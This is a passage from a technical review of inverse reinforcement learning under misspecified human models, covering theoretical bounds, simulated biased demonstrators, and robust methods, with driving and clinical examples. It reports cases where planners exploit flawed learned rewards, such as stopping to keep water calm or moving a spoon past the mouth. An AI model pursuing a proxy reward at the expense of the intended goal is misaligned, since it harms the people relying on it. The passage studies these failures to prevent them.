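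Skalse and Abate give a bound on the true return a planner can lose when it switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. The loss is at most the product of a constant, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. When the distance is large, some such switch must lose a lot of true return, though a particular planner may not make that switch.

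### Errors that do little harm

Some misspecification is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models tolerate an error exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for a slightly different reward. The simplest case is a wrong noise level, which only rescales the inferred reward. Similarly, Villin and colleagues prove that if a nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error.

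In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved a more permissive result for planners that need only the best policy. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward whose best policy is correct, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A clinician who gives the best drug 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random would meet this condition, even though the Boltzmann formula describes that behaviour badly. The guarantee covers the environment where the demonstrations took place, and it requires the correct discount rate and transition model.

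The optimality model has no such tolerance. Even when it is correct, the feasible set contains rewards that are some distance apart, so the model cannot guarantee a smaller distance under any misspecification.

### A wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the demonstrator's, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to stay within any bound below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. Any error in the transition model has the same effect. Both results apply to all three standard behavioral models. Unlike the transfer theorems, they hold even when the planner works in the same environment as the demonstrator and only the analyst's beliefs about the demonstrator are wrong.

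Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 now and a harm of 3 five steps later, like a sedative that might calm a patient at once but delay waking. A demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.7 weighs the harm at 3 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.50, and takes the action. An analyst who assumes a rate of 0.99 concludes from this choice that the harm times 0.99⁵ is less than 1, so the harm must be below about 1.05.

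With a noisy demonstrator the analyst gets an exact figure instead of a limit. If β is 1, the demonstrator takes the action 62% of the time, and the analyst can solve for the harm:

| Assumed discount rate | Inferred harm |
|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 3.00 |
| 0.71 | 2.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 |

Every row predicts the 62% exactly, so the analyst can't determine which row is right from any amount of data on this choice. But the rows give different predictions for other choices. If the harm came after two steps instead of five, the demonstrator would weigh it at 1.47 and usually decline, while a planner using the last row would weigh it at 0.52 and go ahead.

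In the second row, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the inferred harm by only 7% because the example has only one unknown. The change can be larger in the theorem, where the analyst may also attach large rewards to the steps in between, as in the example of the step-down unit. Skalse and Abate point out that assumptions about the true reward don't help, because for every true reward there is a misleading one that the analyst could infer instead. Limiting the rewards that the analyst may infer does help. For example, if only a single transition can carry a reward, shaping is impossible. But the true reward must also have that form, and a driver's reward does not.

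People may not have a fixed discount rate. Research on human choice suggests that *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight on a reward drops steeply at first and then more slowly, fits their choices better. It can make someone plan to do a tedious task tomorrow and then put it off again the next day. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL with a wrong model, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish such a task and waits until the last one. After six days of delay, an algorithm that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability. When Alice does the task, the first algorithm attributes all her behavior to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate.

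Skalse and Abate leave open whether a version of their discounting theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters.

### Small departures from the predicted behaviour

The assumed model might instead have the right discount rate and transition model but predict slightly wrong action probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that this can be just as bad. However small the difference between real and predicted behaviour, the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models do not guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, so the inferred reward may rank all policies in reverse order.

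A driver whose only choice is between two lanes, and who prefers the left by 0.01, picks the left lane 50.25% of the time when β is 1. If a slight habit of drifting right reduces that to 49.75%, the analyst infers the opposite preference. Even without that habit, the analyst would need about 160,000 observed choices to bring the standard error down to half the gap between 50.25% and 50%.

This result is less alarming than it looks. Skalse and Abate note that the proof relies on rewards very close to a trivial one, under which all policies are equally good. They also note that people are unlikely to have such near-trivial rewards and learning algorithms are unlikely to produce them. The driver in the example also loses only 0.01 by ending up in the wrong lane. STARC counts this as a complete reversal because it rescales every reward to the same length.

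A minimum reward size excludes the counterexample only if it applies to what remains after shaping and redistribution are removed. Otherwise, adding 100 to the reward for both lanes would meet the minimum without changing behaviour. The requirement rules out demonstrators who hardly care what they do. This is a reasonable assumption for most drivers and clinicians, whose behaviour is far from random. The results on discount rates and transition models hold without this requirement, for rewards of any size.

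### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, such as feature weights, and measure the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. If a person chooses between two options 60% to 40% and the model predicts an even split, the divergence is about 0.02.

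For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model, they first construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the square of the largest distance between two possible values of θ, so it is unbounded if the range of θ is unbounded.

Hong and colleagues give an example with a single recorded action on a scale from 0 to 1. The person prefers low settings when θ is near 0 and high settings when it is near 1. The recorded action is 1, so the analyst infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is about 0, but the person greatly overrates a very narrow range of settings around 1. Because this range can be arbitrarily narrow, the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's prediction. The construction puts such a range around every action in the dataset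 and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues call this adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, since the person would almost never choose a setting just outside the range around a recorded action.

Their positive theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has started to lose favour as θ rises must not regain it. If this holds for both the real and the assumed behaviour, then on average over datasets

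(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence averaged over the states that the person visits. Because the error is squared, reducing D by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on the error itself by a factor of 10.

The limit on the error depends heavily on c. In a Boltzmann choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. If p stays between about 28% and 72% over the whole range of θ, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.02 limits the error to about 0.45. If p can reach 99%, c is about 0.01, and the same divergence limits the error only to about 2. For an event that people almost always avoid, such as a crash, c is close to zero and the theorem barely limits the error.

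Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also work out how D depends on particular biases. If the person's discount rate is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

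where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The limit shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate, which is encouraging, but it is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. Even two policies that put 99% of their probability on opposite options in a two-way choice have a divergence of only about 4.5. The formula for a wrong transition model has a similar weakness, so the practical case rests mainly on experiments.

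### Gridworlds, a moon lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues first ran tests on three small grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal worth θ. The true θ was 3, and the analyst considered values from 1 to 4. The grids also contained lava, which trapped the agent with no reward, and a waypoint, which trapped it with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that risk and headed for the distant goal too often. Others discounted the future too heavily and stopped at the waypoint. The analyst assumed they were all noisily optimal. In every grid the error in θ grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and no small divergence produced a large error.

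The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

The researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single cloned policy on the pooled recordings. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the analyst a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the cloned human policy. The more closely the model matched the human policy, the smaller the error in the pad's estimated position.

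This evidence is encouraging but limited. The "human" demonstrator was a blend of ten people, which may hide differences between them. The improved models were mixtures that already contained the right answer, but a researcher who adds a theory of human error to a model may improve some predictions and worsen others. Most importantly, every test inferred a single number whose role in the reward the analyst already knew, whereas a planner for city driving or intensive care has to weigh many things against one another.

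### Why the verdicts differ

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between two rewards' parameters, which can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because they could not put an upper limit on the loss in performance. A planner may use the reward in an unknown environment, and some environments magnify even small disagreements between rewards. They acknowledge that better measures exist.

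Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward and every inferred reward that fits, whereas the theorem by Hong and colleagues bounds the average error for one true reward.

The most important assumption Hong and colleagues make is that only one θ fits the data best. They treat identifiability as a separate matter. But if shaping can change θ without changing behaviour, the probabilities have no curvature in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The assumptions of Hong and colleagues therefore exclude the freedom that Skalse and Abate use to turn a small error in the discount rate into a large error in the reward. A reward with a few hand-chosen features and well-spread data may be close to the case Hong and colleagues describe, while a neural network that can assign any value to any transition is closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe.

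### What a driving or clinical team could check

A team can check whether the fitted reward is unique, at least when it has only a few weights, by calculating how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move in each direction. If the fit barely changes in some direction, the data don't determine the corresponding trade-off. The team can also refit the reward under several plausible discount rates, as in the table above, and see whether the planner's choices change. The range of rates should be wide because estimates of human discount rates differ greatly. If the choices change, the team can't tell from the records which rate is right, but it knows which decisions depend on the rate.

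The behavioural model needs the transition model that the demonstrator believed in, which is hard to check against data. Engineers can compare predicted braking distances with measured ones, and clinicians can compare predicted blood pressures with recorded ones, but these comparisons do not show what the demonstrator expected to happen. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

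Predictive accuracy is a weak check too. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the correct goal could do worse if it gets small details wrong. If the reward can take any form, the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models can also reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. In that case, a perfect fit is no evidence that people decide the way the model assumes.

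### Could a computer learn the biases as well?

An algorithm could avoid assuming a person's biases by inferring them together with the person's reward from the same records, but many combinations will fit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest combination does not solve this problem. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a preference for joint simplicity always leaves degenerate solutions available.

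A driver who stops at red lights could be perfectly rational and want only to perform exactly the recorded actions. The driver could also want nothing and stop by reflex, or want to run every red light but always choose the worst available action. These three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those not yet recorded, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

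The degenerate accounts are also simple. Each needs only a description of the driver's behaviour and one short statement, such as "the driver wants all of this". A realistic account has to describe both what the driver wants and how tiredness, impatience and misjudged distances interfere with achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is likely to be more complicated than the degenerate ones, so an algorithm that favours simpler accounts would tend to reject it.

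The theorem concerns inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, so researchers usually respond by adding other information. They can restrict the biases they consider, as Steinhardt and Evans did when they allowed Alice to be either noisily optimal or a hyperbolic discounter. That rules out the driver who always chooses the worst action, but only because a person decided to exclude that possibility. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

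*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. Researchers can then learn how people fall short of a known goal and use this to infer unknown goals. A driving simulator could supply such data, for instance by paying volunteers for each minute saved and fining them for each collision. A hospital could set clinicians a stated goal for a simulated patient. The method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when the goal is their own, but a clinician's errors in a quiet training room may differ from those at the end of a night shift.

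## Simulation experiments with deliberate errors

Proofs about misspecification describe the worst case or bound the average error. Researchers run simulations to find out how much harm an ordinary mistake does. They choose a reward, simulate an agent that pursues it with a known flaw such as short-sightedness, and give an IRL algorithm only the agent's behaviour. Because they know the true reward, they can measure how wrong the inferred one is.

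### Short-sighted and over-optimistic demonstrators

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight ways in which people depart from perfect planning. An ideal planner values a state V(s) by this rule:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the transition model. Each simulated bias changes one part of the rule. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, inflating the probability of good outcomes gives optimism, and lowering γ or looking only a few steps ahead gives short-sightedness.

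Their first tests used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidate rewards. They scored inference by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the analyst finally gives the true reward. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an analyst with no data has a log loss of 4.16. An analyst who becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than making no inference at all.

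Chan and colleagues found that when the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality but the demonstrator had a different bias, the wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In such cases, it could be better to ignore the demonstrations.

They illustrate this with a short-sighted demonstrator on a grid, who walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the planning horizon. The analyst assumes that the demonstrator saw both and infers that the far reward can't be much larger than the near one. Suppose, for illustration, that the near reward is 1 and three steps away, the far one is 4 and eight steps away, γ is 0.99 and β is 10. The Boltzmann formula then gives the demonstrator's choice a probability of less than one in 500 billion, so a single observation is enough for the analyst to effectively rule out the true rewards.

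With the correct model of the bias, however, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect planning. For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength of the bias improved the inference. In a simulated merging task, the unknown was which of four weights a driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two slower cars whatever the weight was. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged when the weight was low, but went off the road to overtake when it was high.

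| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return when acting on the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

A random guess among four weights would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so the analyst learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. The last two columns come from a second algorithm that returns a single set of weights. A similarity of 1 means the inferred weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. The weights inferred from the seven-step drivers were badly wrong, but acting on them still earned 86% of the best return, measured from a baseline of driving straight on. These figures make the algorithm look better than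 it is, because the researchers started its search from the true weights.

The analyst also knew the exact planning horizon. When the analyst instead assumed Boltzmann rationality in the car task, inference again became much worse. An approximately correct model was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, usually gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

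### Trying to learn the bias from data

Nobody knows the planning horizon of a real driver, so it would help to learn the bias from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Their 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner, an underconfident planner, and a noisy version of each of these six.

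They represented the demonstrator's way of planning by a neural network whose layers mimic the steps of a planning algorithm. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. In the other version they knew no rewards. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations. The measure was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results over the demonstrators gives:

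| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, near-optimality assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Neural planner, optimality assumed | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, Boltzmann rationality assumed | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner, bias learned with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner, bias learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |

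Among the neural planners, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network at all. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. The first column of the table supports their conclusion, but the second does not, because the exact planner did very badly with noisy demonstrators. It assumed almost no noise, and an exact planner that assumed the right amount might have done well in both columns.

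The systematic biases did little harm here. Inference with the exact planner wrongly treated the five noise-free biased demonstrators as near-optimal, yet still recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward. Chan and colleagues found much greater harm, probably because they used a stricter measure, log loss, which depends on getting every reward right. Shah and colleagues suggest that a planner on their grids needs only the location of the best square, since it can go there and stay, and that most biased demonstrators eventually reach that square. Driving and medical treatment involve constant trade-offs, so identifying only the best destination is unlikely to be enough.

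Shah and colleagues also tested joint training of the network and rewards without the initial training on optimal behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, this method predicted 72.4% of actions on new grids, the best score of any method, but the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, and its rewards earned 98.1%. Choosing between these two methods by predictive accuracy would therefore lead to the worse rewards.

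Even the successful versions relied on the demonstrator having the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different mental shortcuts for different tasks.

### Demonstrators of mixed quality

Hospital records and traffic recordings combine the decisions of many people, some more skilled than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and walked past the other 19. They measured how far the truly optimal route's score under the inferred reward fell below the best possible score, so 0 is ideal.

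Adding demonstrators hardly helped maximum-entropy IRL. Its error was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all 20, although together they knew every shortcut. The method gives high rewards to common behaviour, and at any one shortcut 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing. The error fell from 0.594 to 0.330 when the researchers instead added demonstrators who each knew one more shortcut than the last, ending with an optimal one.

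Kim and colleagues also tested a method that keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a set limit, then picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. When each demonstrator knew one shortcut, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The choice of reward matters because one that scores everything equally would have an error of 0. The method needs that limit for each demonstrator, and a hospital would find it hard to set one for each of its doctors.

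Other models describe differences between demonstrators in more detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates how accurately each person judges the reward and how randomly they act. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who attend to some features and neglect others. Without this allowance, a driver who concentrates on the car ahead and forgets the cyclist would appear not to care about cyclists.

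### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's skill can also change during the recording. Suppose a trainee doctor picks the better of two drugs in 50 of the first 100 cases and 90 of the next 100. An analyst who pools the cases sees a rate of 70% and, with β set to 1, infers that the drugs differ in value by 0.85. The later cases alone would give a difference of 2.2.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved what an observer can infer in such cases. They first consider a learner whose average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one will do almost as well as the learner. But the observer can't always learn how the other actions compare, which is also true when the demonstrator is always optimal.

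The observer can learn more from a learner who keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while their estimates of the rewards improve. If the observer estimates rewards from how often the learner takes each action, the average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows. This guarantee is weak when the learner hardly ever takes some action, such as prescribing a rarely used drug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran no experiments, so the closest test is Hong and colleagues' simulation of partly trained lunar-lander pilots.

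### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

Even a skilled demonstrator's data can mislead if it contains a *spurious feature*, which accompanies good behaviour without being part of what makes it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a simulated agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops, so in successful trips calm water coincides with reaching the goal. An agent rewarded for calm water can therefore earn the reward by stopping anywhere, without reaching the goal.

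Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed measurements in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of from demonstrations alone, but their formula has the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

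| Simulated robot task | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative behind the head, so a planner that minimizes it keeps moving the spoon past the mouth. The resulting policy scored 277 under the learned reward but −27 under the true reward, while the properly trained feeding policy scored 124 and 129, so the fault was in the learned reward and not the planner. In the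 reaching task, Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost steadily as they removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles.

Demonstrations alone probably leave even more room for such errors, because they contain fewer failures to compare with the successes. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) tested IRL itself on a grid where three groups of experts took different paths between the same two corners, with most demonstrations following one path. Maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded paths and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. The researchers then added a penalty that favours features with the same relation to good behaviour in every group, and tested it on simulated walking robots. When they changed the robots' body mass after learning the reward, the penalty improved performance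 for three of the five robots and did not harm the other two.

Driving researchers have mostly studied this problem in behavioural cloning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard example, a cloned driver that brakes whenever the dashboard brake light is on, because in the recordings the light comes on when the driver brakes for a hazard. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) reproduces the problem in the CARLA driving simulator by adding icons, which depend on the expert's actions, to the camera image. A reward learned from medical records could have a similar flaw. If recovering patients have fewer blood tests, the reward might favour fewer tests, and a planner could then raise its score by not ordering any.

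### Cautious people in a driving simulator

The planted errors above are guesses about how people behave. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) studied one possible error, risk aversion, in ten people using a driving simulator. The participants had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The researchers fitted their models to one minute of driving and tested them on the next.

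Standard IRL assumes that people are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they minimise the average cost. The risk-sensitive model assumes that they minimise

risk = max over q in B of Σ qᵢ Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the cost if the leading car makes manoeuvre i, q is a list of probabilities for the manoeuvres, and B is a set of such lists, which the researchers infer along with the costs. In effect, the driver prepares for the worst probabilities in B. For the most cautious participant, the inferred probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. If braking would cost 10 and the other manoeuvres nothing, a risk-neutral driver would count this danger as 3 and the cautious participant as 8.5.

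The risk-sensitive model reduced the average error in predicting the gap between the cars by 22.0% for this participant, by 2.6% for a roughly risk-neutral one, and by about 11% across all ten. The difference was clearest when a collision was possible. Once, when the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the participant would move even closer. The risk-sensitive model did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting.

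A risk-neutral model can also lead an analyst to misjudge what a cautious person values. If a driver thinks the leading car will brake with probability 0.6, an analyst who assumes the driver knows the true probability of 0.3 will infer that the driver puts twice as much weight on avoiding a near miss as they really do. For one participant, the estimated weight on avoiding large gaps was 0.23 under the risk-neutral model and 0.64 under the risk-sensitive one.

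Singh and colleagues did not know the participants' true rewards, so they could measure how well each model predicted the driving but not which weight was right. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers don't know a real person's true rewards and can't assign that person a chosen bias. Simulation shows how much error a given bias causes, but not whether people have that bias. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models people with imperfect memory, acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour. Singh and colleagues' ten participants are better evidence that drivers differ in caution, though they risked nothing in a crash and drove for only a few minutes. None of these experiments involved clinicians, so they do not show how short-sighted or cautious clinicians are.

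## Methods designed to withstand reward errors

Nobody can check a real person's reward directly, so some researchers have tried to limit the harm caused by errors in the learned reward. They restrict the reward to a form that should remain valid when the environment changes, plan for many possible rewards at once, learn prohibitions separately from preferences, or collect demonstrations that fewer rewards could explain.

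### Rewards that depend only on the state

Potential shaping can make a reward fit a driver on one road and fail on another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to strip it out by giving each transition a score with two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + [γh(s′) − h(s)]

The part in brackets has the same form as potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. Because g depends only on the state, it can't simply reward the demonstrator's actions. The algorithm, adversarial IRL, learns both parts as follows:

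1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the policy's. The classifier puts the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator at exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of the action.
3. Improve the policy with f − log π(a | s) as its reward, which makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.
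4. Repeat until the classifier can do no better than guess, then keep g and discard h.

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results, the true reward, like g, depends only on the state, and any two states are connected by a chain of links. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A reward like this works under any transition model.

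They state a similar theorem for actions with random results, but the braking example contradicts it. Rewards A and B both depend only on whether the car ends up stopped, skidding or slowed early, yet these rewards produce the same behaviour on a dry road and different behaviour on a wet one. The example meets the linking condition if the car drives on to another junction and sometimes has to queue there. The proof assumes that all the states that can follow a given state have the same potential, but when results are random, the observed behaviour only requires the average potential to be the same for every action.

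In the main test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the original robot scored −58.8 and failed to move forward. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130.3 with a different gait, in which the robot turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. In a maze where the researchers moved a wall after training, the agent reached the goal consistently only with the version of their method whose reward depended on the state alone. When the reward could also depend on the action, the agent took the old path, which was now blocked.

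Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment has not changed. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated Half-Cheetah running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. Drivers and clinicians care about some actions in themselves, such as braking hard or giving an unpleasant drug. Engineers can add recent actions to the state, but this brings back some of the freedom that the restriction was meant to remove. The method also requires training a policy in the demonstrator's environment. For a treatment policy, this means training on simulated patients, so errors in the simulator affect the reward.

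### Training against an opponent

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, considered a learner that can't practise in the demonstrator's environment. It knows only how often the demonstrator visits each state, and it has to act somewhere else, like a car learning from recordings of another car with different brakes. They proved that this mismatch costs a maximum-causal-entropy learner at most

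γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. To find d, take the state and action for which the two transition models differ most and add up the changes in all the probabilities. If one percentage point moves from stopping to skidding, d is 0.02. With a discount rate of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 198, while no two policies can differ by more than 200 anyway. The bound therefore promises almost nothing for a long task.

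In a driving version of their three-state example, correct steering on an icy road still puts the demonstrator in a ditch one time in ten. The learner drives on a dry road, where correct steering always works. Standard IRL trains the learner to match how often the demonstrator visits each state, so the learner has to steer into the ditch on purpose one time in ten. If the ditch is worth −1 per step, the road is worth +1 and γ is 0.9, the learner earns 7.2 when it could have earned 9.

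Viano and colleagues add an opponent to account for these accidents. At each step the opponent takes control with a fixed probability, called its strength, and chooses the worst available action. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose the opponent's strength.
2. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
3. Raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than they do, and lower the reward of the others.
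4. Find the learner's best policy against the opponent's best reply, and return to step 2 until the visits match.
5. Use the learner's policy without the opponent.

With a strength of 0.1, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the ditch, so the learner always steers correctly and earns the full 9. The general guarantee, however, is the earlier bound plus a term that grows with the opponent's strength, so judged by this guarantee alone, the method can look worse than standard IRL.

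The researchers tested it on five grid worlds in which up to 20% of the demonstrator's moves and 10% of the learner's were random. The standard method got steadily worse as the mismatch grew. The robust method stayed closer to the best possible return, but sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when the mismatch was small. These results use the best of four strengths between 0.05 and 0.2, which a team could not pick this way without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength to about half of d, using a rough estimate of the demonstrator's transition model.

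The opponent can only choose from the learner's own actions. It can represent a gust that pushes the car sideways, because steering could have the same effect, but it cannot represent a drug reaction that none of the available treatments causes. The method also assumes that the demonstrator acted well in the original environment, so it does not protect against errors in demonstrations from a short-sighted driver.

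### Hedging across several rewards

Bayesian IRL gives a probability for each candidate reward, and a planner that maximises the average return ignores how bad the unlikely cases are. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the first reward (probability 0.9) | 10 | 3 |
| Return under the second reward (probability 0.1) | −50 | 2 |
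| Average return | 4 | 2.9 |
| Average over the worst tenth of cases | −50 | 2 |

A has the higher average return, although it has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. B has the higher average over the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure that financial analysts call *conditional value at risk*. A simpler measure, value at risk, is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with 90% probability. It is 10 for A and 3 for B, so it does not reflect the possible disaster at all.

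Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average and the tail in a method they call BROIL. It maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst cases)

where the user chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and how much of the tail to count. In the example, A scores higher only if λ is above about 0.98. BROIL first draws a large sample of rewards from the posterior. It then solves a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently, to find how often the best policy would take each action in each state. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the policy. Brown and colleagues report that problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

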